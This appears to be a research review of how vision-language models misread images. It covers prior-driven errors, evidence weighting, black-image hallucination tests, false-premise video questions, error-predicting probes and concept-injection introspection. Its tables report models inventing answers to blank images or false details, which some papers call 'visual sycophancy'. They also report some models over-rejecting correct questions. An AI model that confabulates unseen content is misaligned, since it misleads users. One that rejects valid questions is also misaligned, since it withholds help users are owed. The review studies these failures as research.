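| Area | Originals, correct | Altered, correct | Altered, typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of objects | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
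| Medicine | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

On counting tasks, nearly every wrong answer was the typical one. On industrial pictures, GPT-5 did better when the picture contradicted expectations, so prior knowledge doesn't always override what the image shows. The medical result is harder to interpret because the model also got about four in ten of the original pictures wrong.

### Does the extra leg survive?

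Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the output of vision encoders, and it read the leg counts with 95.3% accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, looked for the same information in the final layer of three models. They trained a separate network to redraw the original picture from that layer's visual tokens. The network was trained only on ordinary photographs, so nothing in its training would lead it to add a leg. Two people then counted the legs in the reconstructions of altered animals. The altered count survived in 93.4 to 97.8% of them, although the models scored near zero when asked for the count.

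The reconstruction is strong evidence that the visual tokens still contain the shape of the extra leg. But five legs can be redrawn without being counted. The model also has to count the legs and get that number to the position where it writes its answer, and the reconstruction tests neither step.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn the missing step. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but gains on the other altered subjects were much smaller and less consistent. If the models had only learned to rely on images over knowledge, they should have improved more widely.

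### Following or ignoring the image on request

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. They asked the same question about each picture twice, telling the model once to consider only the image and once to ignore it. Each question had two candidate answers, and the model passed only if it gave the correct one a higher probability both times. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, but six models averaged 14.7%.

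The models tended to rely too much on prior knowledge for counts, weights and settings, and too much on the image for colours and sizes. For example, one model shown a watermelon with a red rind answered "red" even when told to ignore the image and give the rind's usual colour.

To find out whether the problem was specific to pictures, Li and colleagues replaced each image with a sentence that stated the same thing.

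| Instruction | Evidence as an image | Evidence as a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Ignore the evidence | 68.9% | 69.5% |

The models were equally good at ignoring text and images, but much worse at following images than text. The comparison favours text, because the model can read the answer in the sentence but has to work it out from the picture. Still, a general inability to follow instructions does not easily explain the pattern.

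Fine-tuning on pictures of settings alone raised the average pass rate from 14.7% to 52.7%, and the improvement carried over to the other types, though least to counts and weights. The researchers used activation patching in the fine-tuned models to find a band of layers that governed whether the answer followed the image or the prior. The two runs in each pair differed only in the instruction, so the patch shows where the model applies the instruction, which may not be where it loses the information about the fifth leg.

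They also learned a single direction in the hidden states that controls the choice between image and knowledge. Steering the original models along it, without any instruction, raised the pass rate to 37.7%, while steering along a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. Because they had to train this direction, they do not claim that the original models already used it to weigh images against knowledge. The result does mean that a small intervention could get the models to use the information needed for many of the right answers.

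### Translating pictures into words

An encoder and a language model may both represent a concept without the connector being able to match the two. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, propose this as a common cause of many VLM errors. Let v be the visual vector for a concept and w its vector in a language model. They prove that a linear map can turn every v into the matching w if and only if

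$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\;\Longrightarrow\;\sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

for every choice of numbers a. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" among the visual vectors, for instance, it must also do so among the language vectors.

Gideoni and colleagues tested this with analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", covering 746 concepts. Text models ranked the right concept among the ten nearest more than 75% of the time, and vision models did so less than 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that no linear map can connect the two. However, analogies that exist in language and are missing in vision rule out only a linear map from language to vision, but a connector maps from vision to language. The analogies are also only approximate, while the proof requires exact equality.

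Their training experiment is more convincing. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder trained only to classify images, and removed certain concepts, such as umbrellas and pizza, from the paired images and text used to connect the encoder to the language model. The encoder could classify these things, and the language model could already use the words for them. Yet the finished VLM mentioned them in only 21.5% of pictures that showed them, compared with 87.3% when training included the pairs. It described a woman with an umbrella as holding a colourful kite. A VLM can therefore produce a fluent, plausible substitute even when it has encoded the image well, because it never learned which word goes with the visual pattern.

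Ordinary errors are less likely to have this cause, since training data includes plenty of captions with red lights and four-legged dogs. Gideoni and colleagues extended the argument to these errors by training 37 LLaVA models with different encoders. Models did better on four benchmarks of known VLM failures, including MMVP and Vo and colleagues' altered objects, when their visual representations were more similar to the language model's. The correlation was close to zero on two benchmarks that mainly require reasoning, so the result doesn't just reflect better encoders in general. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that increasing this similarity reduces the failures. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute errors about fine detail to training that concentrates on moving visual information into text.

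### Adding up the evidence

A simpler account is that each source of information makes some answers more probable, and the model gives the answer with the most total support. This doesn't require a failed search or a failed translation. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested this account with 2,765 pictures paired with passages that contradicted them. In one pair, the passage describes a grey sky and the picture shows a blue one.

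They measured how strongly each of four models favoured the passage's answer over the picture's, as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. They did this with both sources present (s), with each source alone, and with only the question (π). Subtracting π from the scores for each source alone gives the evidence from the text (e_T) and from the image (e_V). Their model then predicts

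$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi$$

The two weights β are the only fitted values. Suppose the passage contributes 4 in favour of "grey" and the picture contributes −2, with weights of 0.6 and 1 and no prior preference. The total is 0.6 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0.4, which gives "grey" a probability of about 60%. "Grey" is more likely even though the model gives more weight to the image, because the text evidence is twice as strong before weighting.

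The researchers varied the evidence by blurring the pictures and replacing words in the passages. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict cases where both were. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. A rule that follows the more confident source did much worse, which counts against the idea that the models use one source and ignore the other. Adding a term for interaction between text and image barely improved the fit. The weights fitted on blurred pictures and replaced words also predicted the results when the researchers instead blacked out parts of the image and made the passage less relevant.

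In Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V, the weight on text was only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight on images, yet Qwen3.5-4B still followed the text on one of the three datasets, where the text evidence was nearly three times as strong. The "blind faith in text" that others have described may therefore often be a reasonable response to clearer evidence. To rule out a preference for one concept over the other, *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) swaps the two claims, so that the text supports what the picture showed before and the picture shows what the text supported. A model that keeps its answer after the swap prefers that concept and is not following the text.

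The passages in this study were in the prompt, while the knowledge that dogs have four legs is stored in the model's weights. Barua and colleagues did not vary such stored knowledge independently. In Qwen3.5-4B, the prior had only about half to two thirds of the effect that the formula assumes. The additive account is well supported for conflicts between text and image, but it has not yet been tested in the same way for conflicts between stored knowledge and image.

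### Subtracting the prior

Contrastive decoding offers a way to run that test. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image and once with an altered or missing one, and the method boosts words that the real image makes more likely. In a common form, the new score is (1 + α) times the score with the image minus α times the score without it. If evidence e and prior π simply add up, this gives

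$$(1+\alpha)(e+\pi)-\alpha\pi=(1+\alpha)\,e+\pi$$

Contrastive decoding increases the weight of the visual evidence and leaves the prior unchanged. Suppose the image contributes e = 2 in favour of "red" and the prior contributes 3 in favour of "green". The total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the model answers "green". With α at 1, the total becomes 4 − 3 = 1, and the model answers "red". If the visual evidence had never reached the answer, e would be zero and the method would change nothing. Contrastive decoding should therefore correct errors in which the prior outweighed the evidence and leave other errors unchanged, which researchers could check error by error.

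The choice of comparison image matters. "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't mention a dog, so if the comparison image is blank, nothing in the input suggests one. The expectation of four legs comes from recognising the dog in the picture, so the formula would amplify it as if it were visual evidence. A better comparison would be a picture in which the dog is recognisable but its legs are too blurred to count.

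Published gains are a poor test of the prior account, because methods that subtract nothing also work. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a method called AGLA, which combines the outputs for the original image and a version with irrelevant regions masked, raised exact-match accuracy by 3.0 to 7.9 points. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, save the hidden state c from which the model predicts its first word and mix it back into a middle layer at every later word:

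$$\tilde h=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,c$$

The version that adjusts α for each word produced the lowest average CHAIR scores in long captions by three older models, ahead of three contrastive methods. The saved state reflects the prompt and the model's prior as well as the image, so the method does not remove that prior. It may work by limiting the influence of what the model has already written.

Fazli and colleagues also took the 40 most likely words at the final layer and measured how much probability earlier layers gave to that group. The probability built up earlier for true words than for invented ones. Triviño and colleagues suspect that patients accept a false memory too soon for any doubt to arise. If layers are at all comparable to stages of recall, these models show the reverse, since their false words emerge later than their true ones.

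### Search or competition

Competing probabilities explain most of the conflict results. On this account, models should give the typical answer when their prior knowledge is strong and the visual detail is small, as with an extra leg, but not when the detail is plain, as with a red watermelon. The account also explains why models fail a yes/no question about four legs, since the same knowledge makes "yes" more likely. Still, a match between an error and the prior is weak evidence of the cause in any single case, which is a problem for Zhang's "prior-override" class. Models can also give a typical answer with no image at all, as in mirages.

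Ashok and colleagues' results fit retrieval better. The model could identify Stonehenge and had stored the fact, but often produced the fact only when the prompt contained the name. In Moscovitch's terms, the name is a cue specific enough to bring up the memory directly, while the picture requires an intermediate step. Calling the picture weak evidence doesn't explain why it is weak when the model can name what it shows. But a name can lower accuracy when the answer is in the image. Writing the brand name on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, presumably because it strengthened the memory of the usual logo.

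None of these experiments contains the cycle of searching, checking and searching again that defines strategic retrieval in people. Models that reason before answering could in principle do this. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer and then fell, but the tests did not fix the length of the reasoning, and harder pictures may have led to longer reasoning. o3 skipped reasoning on 36% of the questions, and o4-mini used its image tools on only 30%. Telling models to double-check their answers barely helped.

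Researchers could better separate the two accounts by using a cue that directs the model's search without adding visual evidence. They could ask a model to describe each of the puma's legs from left to right before giving a number, and compare this with asking for an equally long description of its fur. If only the leg description raised the probability of "five", the model would have needed help finding and combining evidence it already had. If neither description raised it, but enlarging the extra leg raised it steadily, competition between evidence and prior would be enough to explain the error.

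## Whether models detect an error and fail to act on it

Monitoring could fail in one way if a model detects a problem but answers anyway. Researchers can look for this by planting a problem and checking whether the model detects it. The simplest problem is a black image. If researchers give a model this image and ask what colour the traffic light is, any colour it names is made up. The model can truthfully say only that the image is black.

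### Three tests on a black image

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open VLMs 1,000 questions, each once with the right photograph and once with a black image of the same size. The questions covered the presence of objects, spatial relations, counting and general knowledge. They then ran three tests in a fixed order on each of the 9,000 model-question pairs.

The first test asks whether the black image registers at all. Hong and Quan wrote six sentences that admit a problem, such as "The image is completely black." For each sentence a, they computed S, its average log-probability per token, with the black image and with the photograph. The anomaly score is the largest gain:

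$$\mathrm{LAD}=\max_{a}\bigl[S(a\mid \text{black},Q)-S(a\mid \text{photo},Q)\bigr]$$

Pairs that score 1.5 or lower count as "perceptual blindness". At a score of 1.5, the black image makes each token of the best sentence about 4.5 times as likely.

The second test asks how much the model's output depends on the picture. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

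$$\mathrm{VNS}=\sum_{w}P_{\text{photo}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{photo}}(w)}{P_{\text{black}}(w)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next words w. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 95% and "green" 5% with the photograph, but 20% and 80% with the black image. The score is then about 1.34. Hong and Quan average this score over the 30% of positions in the reply where the two distributions differ most. Pairs that score 1 or less count as a "language shortcut", because the output is much the same without the picture.

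The third test uses the model's reply to the black image. If the model commits to an answer, the pair counts as "visual sycophancy". If it refuses or points out that the image is blank, the pair counts as "robust refusal". A language model classifies the replies and was about 95% accurate on a sample the researchers checked by hand. "Sycophancy" is a loose name, because the experiment puts no pressure on the model. Hong and Quan suggest that "akrasia", acting against one's own better evidence, would fit equally well.

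One published case pairs a photograph of food with the question of what the white cream is used for. The reference answer is "sour cream", so the model was marked wrong when it said that the cream in the photograph was probably ranch dressing. With the black image, the best of the six sentences became about 15 times as likely per token (LAD 2.74), so the pair passed the first test. It also passed the second, with a VNS of 1.29. Given the black image, the model replied that the cream appeared to be sour cream. The pair therefore counts as visual sycophancy, although the model happened to give the reference answer only with the black image.

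The table gives the share of pairs in each class. The overall figures exclude Llama-3.2-90B, an extra model used to study scale. The last column includes every invented answer to a black image, whatever the class.

| Model | Perceptual blindness | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal | Invented an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
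| Pixtral-12B | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.4% | 34.7% | 48.0% | 16.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| All nine models | 5.6% | 18.6% | 28.1% | 47.8% | 46.6% |

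The classes are less clear-cut than their names suggest. In 505 of the 1,672 language shortcuts, the model refused or mentioned the blank image, although outputs in this class are supposed to ignore the picture. Moving the VNS threshold between 0.5 and 2 changes the share of visual sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%. The last column is a firmer result because it depends on neither threshold.

### What registering a blank image amounts to

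Hong and Quan also trained a linear probe at every layer to tell black images from photographs. In all nine models, the best layer's probe was at least 99% accurate, and in eight of them accuracy was above 99.6% from the first layer on. Probes trained on random labels stayed near 50%.

The probe shows that the hidden states register the blank image, but not that they encode an answer or that the model uses this signal when it generates its response. Hong and Quan draw the same narrow conclusion. Detecting the blank is also an easy task for a probe, because a black rectangle differs from every photograph in so many ways. Probe accuracy can't explain how the models behave, since it was near perfect both in Molmo2-4B, which almost always invented an answer, and in Qwen3-VL-32B, which almost never did. It also undermines the label "perceptual blindness", because most of the pairs with that label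 come from Molmo2-4B, whose hidden states separate black images from photographs very well.

The anomaly score is more informative because it uses the probability of sentences the model might write, but the result depends on the type of sentence. A black image makes "The image is completely black" much more probable, but barely raises the probability of "I cannot determine the answer from this image". Using only the second sentence would put 81% of Qwen3-VL-8B's pairs in the "blindness" class, even though that model refuses nearly every time. The score therefore measures whether the model registers a fact about the picture. A working check also requires the model to infer from that fact that the question has no answer, which the score doesn't measure.

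Two people with no background in computer science read 150 of the replies without seeing any scores or labels. The anomaly score separated replies that acknowledged a problem from those that did not, with an AUC of 0.885. The VNS separated changed answers from unchanged ones less well, with an AUC of 0.749. In 20 of the 25 cases of visual sycophancy on which the readers agreed, the model answered directly and gave the user no hint that the picture was blank. A high share is expected because this class consists of committed answers.

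### Scale, abstention and a failed repair

According to Hong and Quan, larger models of the same generation commit to invented answers more often. Their figures support this for Llama, where such answers rose from 45.8% to 76.4% of questions, but in Qwen2.5-VL they fell from 45.8% to 40.4%. Visual sycophancy rose in Qwen2.5-VL because the larger model's output depended more on the picture, which moved many pairs out of the "shortcut" class and into either refusal or sycophancy. The evidence for an effect of scale therefore comes only from two Llama models, and the larger one ran at reduced numerical precision.

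The scores can also help decide which questions a model should decline. When Hong and Quan kept the half of the questions with the best scores, accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of 0.2 points for a random half. Using VNS alone raised accuracy by 4.1 points. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points for Pixtral-12B, the model with the most visual sycophancy. Some of the average gain may come from keeping easier types of question, because the scores barely predict whether a particular answer is right (AUC 0.55 to 0.56).

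Hong and Quan found that preference training did not help Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training made the model's answer to the photograph more likely and its answer to the black image less likely. Accuracy fell by one point, and the rate of invented answers to black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. Hong and Quan suggest that the model memorised the preferred text.

A simpler cause may be that the training questions were chosen with an earlier version of the third test, which compared the probability of the model's reply with that of a fixed refusal sentence. A model's own reply is nearly always the more probable of the two, even when it is also a refusal. The old test therefore counted 4,299 refusals as sycophancy, and the corrected paper replaced it. On the evaluation questions, about two thirds of the pairs that the old test labelled sycophantic for this model were refusals. If the training questions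 were similar, the training mostly punished the refusals it was meant to encourage.

A second attempt, which rewarded successful step-by-step reasoning, raised accuracy on questions that need general knowledge by 24 points. But accuracy on questions about whether objects were present fell from 85.4% to 46.3%, as the model became too cautious.

### False details in film clips

Most users supply a real picture, and the problem is more likely to be a mistake in their question. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models that take video, sound and text together handle such mistakes. Their benchmark, IMAVB, has 500 film clips, each between one and five minutes long. Each clip comes with two questions about the picture and two about the sound, and one question in each pair contains a false detail.

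In one clip, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. The model has to name the colour of a woman's dress, which is red. The misleading version of the question is identical except that it calls the polo shirt blue. The model can choose one of four colours, or answer that a visual detail or an audio detail in the question is incorrect. For the misleading version, the only correct answer is that a visual detail is incorrect.

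The table shows the results and the accuracy of linear probes that separate true from misleading questions. The researchers measured probe accuracy on hidden states after removing features that predict the question's text.

| Model | True visual question, correct | False visual detail, rejected | False audio detail, rejected | Vision probe | Audio probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 67.7% |
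| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 78.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 16.0% | 0.6% | 77.7% | 67.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 65.6% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8% | 16.2% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 79.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 94.0% | 48.6% | – | – |

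Seven models under-reject, answering as if the false detail were true, and four of them never rejected a false audio detail. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro over-reject, which lowers their accuracy on questions without a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues regard such models as more cautious rather than better grounded. That seems too harsh on Gemini. It rejected 94.0% of the false visual details and wrongly rejected at most 49.8% of the questions without a mistake, so it told the two apart far better than chance.

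A model can also fail to reject a question without accepting its description as accurate, just as a person who notices that the shirt is maroon might still answer "red" to be helpful. But the models did little better when asked directly whether the description was accurate. Each model's score is the average of the share of true visual descriptions it accepted and the share of false ones it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Seven of the open models scored between 50% and 54%, and Qwen3-Omni scored 61%.

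Asking for a short explanation as well mainly changed how willing the models were to say "false". With this request, Qwen2.5-Omni rejected 92.2% of false visual descriptions, up from 5.8%, but it also rejected 82.4% of true ones.

### How much of the signal is in the wording

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models encode the mismatch but fail to act on it. This conclusion depends on probes, which may largely be detecting patterns in the questions' wording. A language model wrote the false details, and a simple classifier that counts the words in a question, without using the clip, identified 73.4% of the misleading visual questions and 71.4% of the misleading audio ones. Excluding Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the vision probes beat this classifier by only 3 to 7 points and the audio probes did worse than it, so the evidence that models encode false audio details is weak.

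The researchers tried to remove the text's influence from the hidden states, but they removed only features that predict a particular sentence embedding. A classifier based on that embedding scored just 66.8% on visual questions. The hidden states may still contain other information about the text that helps the word-counting classifier.

Baichuan-Omni-1.5 gives another reason for doubt. Its probe was almost perfect at the second layer, and the researchers attribute this to the raw output of the video and audio encoders. But both versions of a question use the same clip, so that output cannot reveal which version contains the false detail. Something in the text or the processing must be responsible, and the attempt to remove it failed. Running the same questions with a black, silent clip would show how much of each probe's accuracy does not depend on the clip's content.

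No one asked the models what colour the polo shirt was, either. A model samples only 50 frames from a clip of several minutes, so it may never have encoded the shirt. The near-random answers to the direct question are equally consistent with a weak encoding and a failed check. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show that a model has located the contradictory detail.

They also used the signal to adjust the models' answers. A probe trained on 500 of the questions estimated how likely each remaining question was to be misleading, and the method made the two rejection options more likely when the estimate was high. The average of accuracy on true and misleading questions rose by 15.0 points across the eight open models, or by 9.9 points when accuracy on true questions was allowed to fall by no more than 3 points. The gain shows that the probe's output is useful on the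 benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about the models' perception, because the word-counting classifier could presumably be used in the same way with some success.

A little of the signal reaches the output without help. In the seven under-rejecting models, the correct rejection option ranked second among the six options for 23.0% of misleading questions, compared with 15.2% of the matching true ones.

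Several factors could explain why models reject false audio details much less often than false visual ones. The sound descriptions are more abstract, for example a style of music rather than a colour, and so may be harder to verify. The picture can also interfere. Without the video, Qwen3-Omni's rejection rate for false audio details rose by 14.4 percentage points, but most of the other models' rates barely changed.

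### Predicting an error before the first word

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict, before it writes anything, whether it will hallucinate on a normal question with no planted problem. They took 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including POPE and HallusionBench, and had GPT-4 label the answers of eight open VLMs as hallucinated or not. They then trained small neural networks to predict the label from one of three sources: the average output of the vision encoder, the hidden state of the last visual token, or the hidden state of the last question token.

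With hidden states from the final layer, the average AUC was 0.69 for both the encoder and the visual token, and 0.87 for the question token. Several models exceeded 0.9 on the question token, but FastVLM-7B reached only 0.61. A developer could use the score to make a model decline before it starts to answer. For Gemma 3 12B, the best threshold would catch 71% of hallucinations, and 57% of the alarms would be correct.

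These probes may be recognising hard questions rather than detecting errors. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the encoder probe reached an AUC of 0.79, although the encoder never receives the question. Its output therefore cannot indicate that the coming answer is wrong, only that pictures of this kind, such as charts or illusions, tend to come with questions that the model fails. In the same model, the question-token probe reached 0.86 at the earliest layer tested, before the model could have done much to combine the question with the picture.

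The mixture of benchmarks makes this shortcut possible. Models hallucinated on 46.9% of the questions about video and time but only about 7% of the questions on attributes such as colour, so a probe that recognised the type of question would rank the risks fairly well. Such a probe would do worse within a single type, and the question-token probes did fail on video and time, with an AUC of 0.46. They still reached 0.86 on attributes, so the broad type of question can't be the whole explanation. Kogilathota and colleagues do not report how well a classifier would do with only the question, or how well their probes work on a benchmark they were not trained on. The counting error detector discussed earlier has a similar weakness.

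Such a probe also can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question if the model draws its words at random. The model may answer correctly once and wrongly the next time, but the hidden state before the first word is identical in both cases, so the probe gives both answers the same score. That score can only estimate the risk of an error.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a text model's hidden states indicate errors or only hard questions. Across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did. But when replies to the same question were compared, hidden states from partway through a reply, before the model had stated an answer, still helped to separate right replies from wrong ones. Hidden states can therefore carry a signal of error beyond difficulty, at least in text and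 once the model has begun to write.

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports that, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a hallucination detector trained on POPE reached an AUC of 0.87 on Pascal VOC, another image collection, while one trained on Pascal VOC reached only 0.75 on POPE. Some of what such detectors learn evidently applies to more than one dataset.

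### Early and late checks

According to the theory of strategic retrieval, confabulating patients lack a working early check, so false memories feel right to them. The black-image experiments do not quite match this, because a black image makes a true statement about it more likely in Pixtral-12B, yet the model still invents an answer. A closer parallel is the patient who knows of a disability but shows no concern about it.

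The comparison is also awkward because a VLM has no separate stage that withholds an answer. A refusal is one of many possible replies that share the total probability. In the white cream example, the best refusal sentence became about 15 times as likely per token, but the model's actual reply was still about 31 times as likely as that sentence. That ratio overstates the gap because a model's own reply has a built-in advantage. Even so, when an error seems to be "detected but ignored", the detection may have made a refusal more likely, but not by enough to change the reply.

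HALP produces its score before there is an answer to judge. The score therefore resembles a person's sense that a question will be difficult, and it has even less in common with an early check.

The direct true-or-false question about the film clips is the closest thing to a late check, and most of the models failed it. Triviño and colleagues' patients practiced checking their answers for weeks and were corrected as they did so, whereas the models were only given a different prompt.

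### What Qwen3-VL learned

The Qwen3-VL models refused black images in 93% and 98% of pairs, while the older Qwen2.5-VL models did so in about half. Hong and Quan suspect a change in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to respond, though they cannot separate its effect from that of other changes between the generations. If they are right, this training may have repaired a general check on whether an image supports an answer, or it may have only taught the models to refuse black images.

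Hong and Quan also tested the models with random noise and with photographs that contained none of the objects in the question. The table shows how often each model invented content.

| Model | Black image | Random noise | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 14.3% |

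The newer models improved mainly on pictures with nothing in them. The improvement extends to noise, so they did not just learn to recognise black rectangles. But it does not extend to unrelated photographs, where a general check should also have helped and Qwen3-VL-32B did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Both generations had rates on that test well below the 32% to 54% of the other five models, so any ability they have to notice a mismatch seems to predate Qwen3-VL.

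Hong and Quan credit Qwen3-VL-32B with the strongest perception of the nine models because it has the highest anomaly score. However, training a model to say that an image is black would raise that score even if its perception had not improved.

The refusals also depend on the situation. Ben-Levi and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B questions with no image at all. On MicroVQA's multiple-choice questions, the model refused too rarely for them to train a probe on the refusals. The list of options may have made it more likely to pick one, but a general check for missing evidence should have detected a missing image as well as a black one.

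A general check for missing visual information would also have to catch a gap in an otherwise normal picture. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels in scientific charts that couldn't be inferred from the rest of the chart. When they asked GPT-5.2 about a label that had read "Academic Funding", it answered "Customer Support", a category that was not in the chart. It invented unreadable content in 96% of such cases, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71%. Yet both models described the charts almost equally well, and false claims in a caption barely affected either model's descriptions. So GPT-5.2 can follow a picture over misleading text and still fail to admit that it cannot read part of the picture. Qwen3-VL's ability to refuse black images may likewise not extend to other kinds of missing visual information.

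## Whether models can tell what they saw from what they thought

A model may call a red light green because something other than the picture brought up "green", such as phrases it has learned about traffic lights. If it could tell that "green" did not come from the picture, it could leave the word out or mark it as a guess. This ability, called reality monitoring, is hard to test because nobody knows which concepts in an ordinary answer came from the picture. Researchers have therefore started to insert concepts into models deliberately.

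### Concept injection

Concept injection is a form of steering. To inject "bread", a researcher records the model's hidden state just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average hidden state for other words. The researcher then adds the difference to the hidden states while the model responds to an unrelated prompt. In that prompt, the researcher explains that researchers can insert "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.

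*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced this test with nine of Anthropic's Claude models. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, there were no false alarms. The successful replies mentioned the injection before the concept, so the models could not have inferred the injection from their own text. Lindsey also injected a word while the models read an unrelated sentence. All of them could repeat the sentence and name the injected word more often than chance, so the injection did not simply overwrite what they had read.

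### The same test with pictures

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested whether a model mistakes an injected concept for something in an image. They used six VLMs, chiefly Gemma 3 27B, whose language model has 62 layers. They changed each hidden state h by adding a vector for concept c, scaled to the length of h:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v_c$$

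With α at 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the hidden state. "Thought" injections added the vector only where the model writes its answer, so the concept was absent while the model processed the image and the question.

The prompt describes the experiment and includes the statement that "an injected thought is separate from the image you are shown." The model fills in three fields: SEEN (the main object in the image), INJECTED (yes or no) and THOUGHT (one word for the injected thought). The image is either plain gray or shows an object. All 150 concepts are things one can picture, such as a dog, a volcano or an airplane. The researchers used 50 of them to choose the injection layer and strength, and the other 100 gave similar results.

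The strictest score, "clean introspection", requires the model to report an injection, name the concept under THOUGHT and not name it under SEEN. A word counts as naming the concept if a text-similarity model places it closer to that concept than to any of the other 149 concepts. This is lenient, since "loyalty" can count as naming "dog", but requiring the exact word lowers the main result only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

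The table shows Gemma's results with the injection at layer 37 and α at 0.2.

| What the model received | Reported an injection | Named the concept only as a thought | Reported the concept as seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray image, standard prompt | 44.7% | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Gray image, INJECTED field first | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Gray image, Lindsey's introduction, adapted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% |
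| Picture of another object, standard prompt | 15.3% | 2.7% | – |

We can infer from the first row that between 33% and 43% of trials produced no report of either an injection or seeing the concept. Doubling the injection strength raised the share of trials with a report of seeing the concept to 51%, so a stronger injection does not simply make the concept easier to recognise as a thought.

The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Without the sentence that separates thoughts from the image, clean introspection fell to 10.0% and the model reported the concept as seen in 65% of trials. Gemma raised only three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection, but with a paraphrased prompt it reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures of objects. These "thoughts" were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

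None of the other five models convincingly identified the injected concept. The table compares how often each model correctly named the concept in the introspection task and in the "steering only" baseline. In the baseline, the model received the same injection but was asked for the first word that came to mind, with no mention of injected thoughts.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named exactly, introspection task | Named exactly, steering only | Reported as seen |
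|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | – | 48.7% |

LLaVA also reported an injection in 21.3% of trials with a random vector, so most of its detections may be responses to any kind of disturbance. Gemma never reported an injection when given a random vector of the same relative strength.

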